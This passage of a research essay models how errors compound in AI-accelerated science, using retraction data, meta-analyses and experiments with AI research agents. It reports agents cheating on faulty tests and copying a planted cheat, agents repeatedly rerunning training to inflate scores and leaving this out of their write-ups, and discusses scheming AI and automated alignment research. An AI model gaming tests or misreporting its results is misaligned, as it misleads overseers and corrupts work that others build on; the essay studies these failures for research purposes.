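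Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the previous work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and none of the submissions carried an acceptance label. On the first problem, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

Copying can't explain all of the cheating. In the first round after the planted cheat, only six agents in each network could see it, but about 21 of the 191 agents that weren't planted (11%) cheated. Vaid found a likely cause in a separate experiment, where 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the test. The faulty test was a shared flaw that put pressure on every agent at once.

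Of the agents who had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those who had seen an empty record. But the difference nearly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

These experiments measure copied conduct, not inherited false results. No agent's solution depended on a teammate's being correct, so the numbers can't be used to estimate the spread number R. The experiments are more relevant to the own error rate ε, because they show that one accepted bad example can raise it for many agents at once. The earlier simulation in which agents kept accepting a fabricated claim is closer to a test of inheritance, but it measured what agents accepted rather than the results they derived from the claim. Experimenters could measure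 R by planting a wrong lemma in a shared record and counting the later results that depend on it.

### The case of alignment research

Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, may be especially vulnerable to shared errors. One proposal is to have AI agents do this research on their successors. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that this could lead people to deploy a dangerous system they believe is safe, even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone.

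They argue that the research has to produce an overall estimate of the probability that the next AI isn't scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a hidden objective. Researchers can't safely measure this by giving the AI a chance to do serious harm, so they have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and judge how much these reveal about behaviour in real use. Human judgment on such questions is unreliable, and training agents to win human approval would favour errors that people don't notice.

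Researchers must then combine many pieces of evidence. Bowkis and colleagues describe ten papers that each give some evidence that the next AI is safe, but all rest on the same assumption about how AI systems behave. In an invented example, people start with a 50% chance that the AI is scheming, and each paper halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the chance falls to 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that the shared assumption is wrong, in which case the papers would look reassuring whether or not the AI is scheming, the chance is still about 9%. Further papers with the same assumption could hardly lower it.

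Human researchers share assumptions too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect shared errors to be a worse problem with AI because agents share training data and internal parameters, produce more evidence than people can examine, and may use arguments people can't follow. They don't measure how much more correlated AI research would be.

In most sciences, later work eventually exposes such mistakes, but in alignment, one could go unnoticed until a dangerous AI is deployed. Under the plan, each AI also helps to assess its successor, so even a small risk of a bad assessment at each step adds up.

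The best evidence that automation can work comes from problems with clear measures of success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten known alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth). For up to 48 hours, five agents at a time proposed training methods for a small model, tested them on several benchmarks and shared their findings.

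For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the agents chose for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. The agents outperformed the best ideas of 28 experienced researchers on all seven failures the researchers had made proposals for, taking an average of 6.4 hours to do so. But the researchers each had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts.

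The agents' work was highly correlated. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used the same basic approach, in which the model learns from its own non-sycophantic answers. This did little visible harm, since a method that didn't generalise would have failed on the unseen benchmark. The choice of benchmarks mattered more, because when agents optimised for only one, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests. A single flawed benchmark could therefore skew every method built on it.

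Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, and none of their reported methods came from those attempts. However, Claude Opus 4.8 also reviewed the suspected cases, so the count may leave out cheating that the model is bad at recognising in its own work. Some of the safety tests also relied on language models as judges. Anthropic's web version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, states that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. The paper is more cautious, referring only to evaluations chosen in advance.

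Bowkis and colleagues' argument concerns tasks without reliable measures, so the study doesn't refute it. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to such tasks, and they didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further training. The remaining disagreement is about how much of alignment research people can turn into problems with trustworthy tests. Known failures such as sycophancy seem well suited to this, but an estimate of overall safety also has to cover failures that nobody has seen yet, which have no benchmarks.

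## Measured values and the speed at which contamination runs away

Most of the values of ε, κ, L and c used so far were invented. Researchers have measured a few of them, with varying success. The precision needed depends on how close a field is to the runaway threshold, which depends on how fast its researchers reuse each other's work.

### The critical speed-up

With exponentially distributed dependence ages (mean A) and a fixed lag L, F is 1 − exp(−L/A). At coverage c, the effective unvalidated share is therefore 1 − c·exp(−L/A). If AI makes reuse s times as fast and changes nothing else, the mean age falls to A/s, and contamination runs away when

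κ·(1 − c·exp(−sL/A)) > 1

Solving for s gives the critical speed-up:

s > (A/L)·ln(c/(1 − 1/κ))

If κ is 1 or less, the left-hand side of the first inequality never exceeds 1, so no speed-up can push the field over the threshold. The table shows the critical speed-up for A = 4 years and L = 2 years. "Past" means the field is over the threshold at its present speed.

| κ | c = 100% | c = 80% | c = 50% | c = 20% |
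|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 6.1 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 2.9 |
| 1.1 | 4.8 | 4.3 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| 1.2 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 2.2 | past |
| 1.5 | 2.2 | 1.8 | past | past |
| 2 | 1.4 | past | past | past |

Each halving of c lowers the critical speed-up by (A/L)·ln 2, which is 1.4 here. Doubling A or halving L doubles it. If AI also makes validation faster, the critical speed-up applies to how much more reuse speeds up than validation does.

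With full coverage and these values of A and L, speed can push a field over the threshold only if κ is between 1 and about 2.5. With 20% coverage, the range shrinks to between 1 and 1.14. So a field where most errors never come to light will usually either stay below the threshold at any speed or already be over it.

The change at the critical speed is gradual, as it was at κ = 1. With κ = 1.5, full coverage and an own error rate of 1%, the contaminated share is 2.4% at the original speed, about 14% at the critical speed of 2.2, and 47% at twice the critical speed.

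How sensitive is the formula to the two distributions behind it? The ages of dependences turn out to matter little. If few dependences are brand new and most are middle-aged (a gamma distribution with shape 2 and the same mean), the critical speed-ups for κ = 1.1, 1.5 and 2 change from 4.8, 2.2 and 1.4 to 4.0, 2.3 and 1.7. The lag matters far more. If it varies exponentially around a mean of two years, the critical speed-up becomes

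(A/L)·(c/(1 − 1/κ) − 1)

With full coverage, that gives 20, 4 and 2. Some errors are then found almost immediately, which still protects a field that reuses results very quickly.

The condition can also be stated without s, so a research group could check it for its own work without knowing how much AI has sped that work up. With a fixed lag and full coverage, contamination runs away in a field with κ = 1.5 once the average age of the results the field depends on falls below 0.91 times the lag. The threshold is 1.44 times the lag for κ = 2 and 0.42 times the lag for κ = 1.1.

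### How often new results are wrong

The retraction rate is a lower bound on the error rate in biomedicine. Between February 2024 and October 2026, journals retracted 0.041% of the 10.5 million papers that Mohasel Arjomandi followed. The true error rate is surely higher, but retractions can't show by how much, because they depend on how hard people look for errors. Journals retracted 246 papers for paper-mill reasons in 2020 and 6,782 in 2023, and paper mills' output is unlikely to have grown 28-fold in three years.

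The most direct evidence on research done by AI agents comes from an evaluation by the research group Epoch AI. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how two agents tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen. Each agent had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for slower training, and Claude Fable 5 achieved no improvement.

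Both agents overstated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would produce a better score, and their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned the reruns only briefly and only for some metrics, and Sol's write-up didn't mention its own.

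An inflated score counts as an own error here because a later method that relies on the gain won't get it. The agents also exaggerated how new their methods were, but that wouldn't harm anyone who built on them. Two misleading write-ups out of two are consistent with any error rate above about 16%, even if the runs were a random sample. The sample wasn't random, because both agents faced the same very hard problem, and an agent that can't find a real improvement has more reason to invent one.

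Lower rates come from easier or better-defined work. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4% of attempts to fix known alignment failures. In Gusev and Bernal Neira's study, 30% of the agents' certified bounds failed a recheck, but nearly all of those failures came from one faulty checker and so count as a single error. A rate of 2% to 30% seems reasonable for unreviewed AI-run research, and a project's place in that range probably depends mostly on how well a computer can check the answer.

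Two other evaluations measure whether agents succeed, not whether their results are right. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) had agents spend six days on the central questions of two unpublished papers, whose authors graded the output. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. An agent that honestly reports this lack of progress has made no error. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work and found that none met the standard expected of an employee. Work can fall short of that standard because it is wrong, incomplete or badly written.

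### How many earlier results a new one needs

κ is the hardest quantity to estimate and the one on which runaway depends most. The best data come from medicine, where reviewers combine trials by an explicit calculation that other people can repeat with one trial left out.

In *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) started with 1,330 retracted randomised trials and searched for systematic reviews that had pooled the trials' data with other data in a meta-analysis. They found 4,095 such meta-analyses in 847 reviews and reproduced the original results of 3,902. They then recalculated these 3,902 meta-analyses without the retracted trials.

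| What changed without the retracted trials | Share of meta-analyses |
|---|---|
| Direction of the effect | 8.4% |
| Statistical significance | 16.0% |
| Direction or significance | 20.6% |
| Direction and significance | 3.9% |
| Size of the effect, by more than half | 15.7% |

These percentages give a rough estimate of κ. The typical meta-analysis contained six or seven trials, one of them retracted. If the other trials matter as much as the retracted one, the average number of trials that could each change the result alone is about seven times the percentage in the table. That makes κ about 0.3 if a result fails only when both direction and significance change, 0.6 if it fails when the direction changes, and 1.4 if a change in either is enough. Whether κ is above or below the threshold of 1 therefore depends on what counts as a wrong result.

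The estimate is biased, but the direction of the bias is hard to determine. Fabricated trials may report unusually large effects, so removing one could change the result more than removing a typical trial. On the other hand, leaving a trial out distorts the result less than including it with the wrong data. Larger meta-analyses were less fragile. The odds of a change in direction were 2.6 times as high with 10 studies as with 20 or more, as one would expect if the sound trials outweigh the bad one.

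The same data allow an estimate of the spread number R. Xu and colleagues state that a retracted trial contaminates an average of about 13 meta-analyses in three reviews, but that average covers only the 312 trials that entered any meta-analysis. Across all 1,330 retracted trials, the average is about three meta-analyses and 0.6 reviews. Counting only the meta-analyses whose direction or significance changed gives an R of about 0.65, and counting only the 68 reviews whose conclusions changed substantially gives about 0.05.

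Those 68 reviews fed into 157 guideline documents, an average of 2.3 each. This count probably overstates the damage, because Xu and colleagues looked for guidelines that summarised evidence from an affected review, and in one of their own examples the guideline didn't use the affected outcome. But they searched only for English-language guidelines, so they will have missed some.

Outside medicine, few results come with a calculation that other people can rerun, so estimates of κ have to rely on how papers cite each other. van der Vet and Nijveen recorded where the original studies in their network mentioned the retracted *Nature* paper. They found 14 mentions in introductions, 17 in discussions, 3 in results sections and 1 in a methods section. If only the four in results and methods sections mark essential dependences, that would be 7% of the 57 papers that cited it directly. A typical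 biomedical paper in Mohasel Arjomandi's data has 34 references, so if 7% of them were essential, κ would be 2.4.

Retraction data give a much lower estimate of κ. Mohasel Arjomandi found that 0.27% of papers citing one retracted paper were later retracted, compared with 0.035% of papers citing none. If inheritance explained the whole difference, each reference would have about a 0.24% chance of being essential, and κ would be 0.08. Comparing papers within the same journal and year shrinks the difference and lowers κ to about 0.02. Journals seldom retract a paper because one of its inputs failed, so estimates of κ based on retractions are far too low.

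The estimates from these two methods differ by a factor of about a hundred, and neither method can show whether a field's κ is above or below 1. Part of the problem is that a paper contains many claims, so a useful measurement has to track claims instead of papers. Nearly all of the 28 reviews that cited the *Nature* paper repeated its finding as fact. Each of these contained a contaminated claim, but the rest of the review could be sound. Counting those reviews as contaminated would raise κ to about 19.

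It can even be uncertain whether a retracted finding was wrong. Van der Vet and Nijveen mention two later papers, by other groups, that suggest the retracted finding may have been right.

Citation losses don't help estimate κ either. *Quantifying the Dynamics of Harm Caused by Retracted Research* defines harm as how many fewer citations a paper receives than similar papers, so its finding that harm grows with distance from a retracted paper is about how much attention papers get, not whether their results are correct.

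The approach of Xu and colleagues could work well for machine learning. Experimenters could take a published result, replace one input at a time (such as a dataset, a baseline or a software library), rerun the code, and count how often the conclusion changes. Until somebody does this, any value of κ for machine learning is a guess.

### How long errors last and how many come to light

The trials in the study by Xu and colleagues took a median of 21.3 months from publication to retraction. The middle half took between 12.1 and 89.8 months. The *Nature* paper took 14 months.

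These figures cover only errors that somebody exposed. They also leave out recent trials that journals will retract years from now, which makes the typical lag look shorter than it is. A large part of the lag comes after someone reports a concern. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate of 22.1 months for the median time from that report to the journal's first correction.

The wide spread of lags affects the critical speed-up. A rough approximation divides errors into four equal groups with lags of 6, 16, 45 and 130 months, values chosen to fit between the measured quartiles. With A = 4 years and full coverage, the critical speed-up is 9.2 for κ = 1.1, 2.3 for κ = 1.5 and 1.1 for κ = 2, compared with 4.8, 2.2 and 1.4 under the fixed two-year lag. The value falls at κ = 2 because very late retractions hurt a field with a high κ even at today's speed, and it rises at κ = 1.1 because very early retractions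 protect a field with a low κ at much higher speeds. The 9.2 depends almost entirely on the group with a 6-month lag, the part of the distribution that the quartiles constrain least.

Reviewers also keep using trials after they are retracted. Of the 847 reviews, 324 appeared after a journal had retracted at least one of their trials, adding about 62% to the 523 that appeared before any retraction. Some of the later reviewers may have finished their searches before the retraction notice came out, but their readers were misled either way.

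Coverage is harder to measure than lag, because nobody knows how many errors remain undiscovered. Retractions alone must cover very few of them. The Open Science Collaboration failed to reproduce 64 of 100 psychology findings. If only one in ten of those failures meant the original was wrong, and biomedicine were similar, a retraction rate of 4 in 10,000 would cover less than 1% of wrong results. But researchers also drop results informally, after a failed attempt to use them or a conversation at a conference, and no database records these decisions.

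Near the threshold most contamination is inherited, so it matters most whether people expose inherited errors as well as original ones. The evidence is discouraging. *Quantifying the Dynamics of Harm Caused by Retracted Research* cites a test in which researchers flagged 88 articles that cited retracted work and wrote to their authors, who replied in 44 cases and took corrective action in 11. Some of the other articles may have needed no correction, since most citations are background. But the reviews that Xu and colleagues studied had all used the retracted data in a calculation, and they also report that most of these were never corrected.

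*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined what 24 automated research systems release to the public. 83% release code, but only 38% release the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a particular run. An outsider would have needed such traces to discover that Epoch AI's agents had rerun their experiments until the score improved. The upper limit on outsiders' coverage is therefore roughly 38% for errors of this kind, and closer to 83% for errors that show up when someone reruns the code. These are upper limits because people often don't check the material available to them.

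Ding and colleagues also looked at nine systems that run the whole loop from hypothesis to test without human intervention. Only one, which predates language models, had an external check on its results built into the loop. Seven of the others only reran experiments mechanically. These counts are less certain than the release rates, because a second reader agreed less often about such judgments than about which files a system releases.

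### How fast researchers reuse results

The speed-up s in the formula compares how soon people build on a result now with how soon they did before AI. Nobody seems to have published that number, although there are many measurements of related things.

*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) tracks how much OpenAI's researchers use agents, how they spend their time, how many lines of code they change and how many experiments they run. These measures don't include the age of the results that new work depends on. Udinmwen (2026) reports from OpenAI's figures, in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, that agents complete without help 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models. Research that needs both kinds of task will advance at the pace of the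 slower one.

Measures of agent use can be especially misleading. OpenAI runs 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday in its research organisation. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that this figure counts running time, not discoveries. *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* (Emberson) values the agents' work at the prices OpenAI charges customers. A quantity that doubles monthly grows about four-thousandfold in a year, but OpenAI's research has not become four thousand times as fast.

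A controlled experiment is more informative. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Participants had eight hours to make a program for training models run faster, using either a newer model, Fable 5, or an older one, Opus 4.6, assigned at random. People with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance the other group reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

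That number compares two AI models, so the speed-up over working without AI could be larger. It also covers only one task. Suppose half of the time between one result and the next that uses it goes to this kind of work, and half to waiting for computers or experiments. A speed-up of 1.8 on the first half makes the whole cycle only 1.3 times as fast, and even instant work would make it only twice as fast. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) names limited computing power and the need for real-world data as possible bottlenecks. Even with instant work, a field with κ = 1.5, full coverage and the values of A and L in the table would stay just below its critical speed-up of 2.2.

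This reassurance doesn't extend to agents that build on each other's work. Gusev and Bernal Neira's swarms went through many rounds of theoretical research in a few weeks, so the results an agent used were often days old. That is at least a hundred times faster than a human field in which essential dependences average two years. The risk of runaway depends on how the age of these dependences compares with the time it takes to find errors. If κ is 1.5 and the average dependence is a week old, errors must come to light within about eight days to prevent runaway. The agents in that project did find errors quickly, but no comparably quick check exists for a claim that needs a new experiment.

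The mean age A before any speed-up is also uncertain. Reference lists show publication years, but they don't separate the work a paper depends on from the work it cites as background. A machine-learning paper might cite mostly recent work while depending on a ten-year-old dataset. The values used below, four years for medicine and two for machine learning, are assumptions.

### A projection that its author withdrew

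It's easy to get such numbers badly wrong. In January 2026, H. Kemal İlter released an audit of 50 survey papers about language models. The audit reported that 17.0% of the surveys' citations led to no identifiable work and treated this as evidence that AI tools were inventing references. It then used the 17% in a model in which citation errors accumulate irreversibly from one generation of surveys to the next.

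After a reader asked how the 17% fitted with other figures in the paper, İlter checked the method. The first audit had extracted citations from PDF files, where missing spaces joined identifiers to the words after them. The software found no match for these garbled identifiers and recorded the references as invented. It also counted fragments of tables as references. The corrected version, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026), released that November, reports 13 fabricated references among 9,012 that could be checked, or 0.14%.

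None of the 939 citations that the first audit classified as phantoms corresponded to a fabricated reference. Nine of the 13 fabrications were in papers from which the software had extracted no citations at all. İlter withdrew the projections and leaves open whether later papers copy fabricated references.

How much the mistake would have mattered depends on whether κF is below or above the threshold. If both rates are treated as own error rates in the contamination equation, then at κF = 0.5 the contaminated share is 28% for the first rate and 0.28% for the second. The projection is wrong by the same factor of about a hundred as the measurement, so a forecast below the threshold can be no more accurate than the measured error rate it uses. At κF = 1.5, which is above the threshold, the shares are 72% and 58%. The forecast there depends little on the error rate, and most of the uncertainty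 comes from κ and F.

Neither rate is really an estimate of ε, because a fabricated reference may support nothing important, and a real one may not support the claim it is attached to, which İlter didn't check. The rate also depends on whether it is measured per reference or per paper. The 13 fabrications made up 0.14% of references, but they were in 4 of the 50 surveys, or 8%. If they had been spread at random, about 23% of the surveys would have contained one. Eleven of the 13 were in two papers, which suggests that a paper's own errors cluster by author or method and that an average is a poor guide to any particular paper.

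The correction is also a small data point for L and c. A reader's question exposed the error after ten months, although the paper was freely available and its code and data were public. İlter's improved automatic check was still a weak detector. It flagged 49 candidates, of which only 5 were actual fabrications, and it missed the other 8. İlter found those 8 by going through the doubtful entries with an AI assistant's help, and no second person checked the verdicts.

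### Three cases

Clinical evidence is the best measured of the three cases and probably the least prone to runaway contamination, more because of the shape of its dependency graph than the size of κ. A meta-analysis depends on trials, but a trial's result rarely depends on an earlier one, because the investigators collect new data. The hubs, or heavily used results, therefore have few inputs of their own. An error can pass from a trial to a review and perhaps to a guideline, but it rarely spreads further.

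Speed can still make clinical evidence worse, but only by a bounded factor. With the four lags used earlier, A = 4 years, and full coverage, about 49% of the trials in a review are too recent for their errors to have been found. If AI let reviewers include every trial immediately, that share would approach 100%, and inherited errors in reviews would roughly double. With lower coverage the increase would be smaller, because reviews already inherit more of the errors. This would change if AI systems began to generate trial data from models trained on earlier trials, since trials would then have essential inputs.

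Nobody knows which side of the threshold AI-run machine-learning research would fall on, because plausible values put it on either side. If the mean age before the speed-up is two years, the critical speed-up is 2.4 with κ = 1.5, a lag of six months and 60% coverage, but 13 with κ = 1.2, a lag of three months and 80% coverage. With κ = 2, a lag of a year and 30% coverage, the field would be past the threshold without any speed-up. With κ below 1, it would be safe at any speed.

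L is uncertain, but it is probably short in machine learning, because experiments are cheap to repeat compared with clinical trials and a method that doesn't work often fails visibly when someone tries to use it. But agents that reuse each other's results within days need a lag of only days, which they would get only if they routinely reran an earlier experiment as part of using its result.

Alignment research has the worst values where its claims can be tested only in deployment. A claim that a training method prevents a rare, harmful behaviour might stay untested until people deploy a system and the right situation arises. Suppose testing takes two years and exposes 30% of errors, and the mean dependence age is two years. Then, at today's speed, contamination runs away if κ is above about 1.12. If testing takes only one year and exposes half of the errors, the threshold rises to about 1.4.

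Acceleration isn't the main problem in this case, because slowing the research down would barely move the threshold. It would delay the damage, since contamination takes several rounds of research to build up. Better tests before deployment would help more because they would both lower L and raise c. Relying on arguments that don't all depend on the same untested claim would help by lowering κ, as long as their errors are independent.

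High error rates also make the distinction between safe and runaway fields less clear here. If 10% of new results had an error of their own, the same lag and coverage would give a contaminated share of 24% at κ = 0.8 and 59% at κ = 1.5. The field at κ = 0.8 is below the threshold, but few people would want to rely on its overall conclusion that a system is safe.

In the table, "measured" values come from a count in a study, "inferred" values are calculated from counts or other values in the table plus assumptions, and "assumed" values come from judgment alone. The machine-learning and alignment columns use the same κ and A, so their critical speed-ups differ only because of L and c.

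| Quantity | Clinical evidence | AI-run machine-learning research | Alignment claims testable only in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own error rate ε | at least 0.04% (measured, all biomedical papers); 1–5% (assumed) | 2–30% (inferred) | 5–30% (assumed) |
| Dependence number κ | 0.3–1.4 for meta-analyses (inferred); near 0 for trials (assumed) | 0.8–2 (assumed) | 0.8–2 (assumed) |
| Validation lag L | median 21 months, middle half 12–90 (measured, retracted trials) | 3–12 months (assumed) | 1–3 years (assumed) |
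| Coverage c | 10–50% (assumed) | 30–80% (assumed) | 10–50% (assumed) |
| Mean age A before the speed-up | 4 years (assumed) | 2 years (assumed) | 2 years (assumed) |
| Speed-up of reuse s | 1–2 (assumed) | 1.3 with human researchers (inferred); 100 or more within agent swarms (inferred) | 1.3–10 (assumed) |
| Critical speed-up | none, because chains are short (inferred) | about 2.4 at κ = 1.5; from already past to none over the whole range (inferred) | already past if κ is above 1.1–1.4; none if κ is 1 or less (inferred) |
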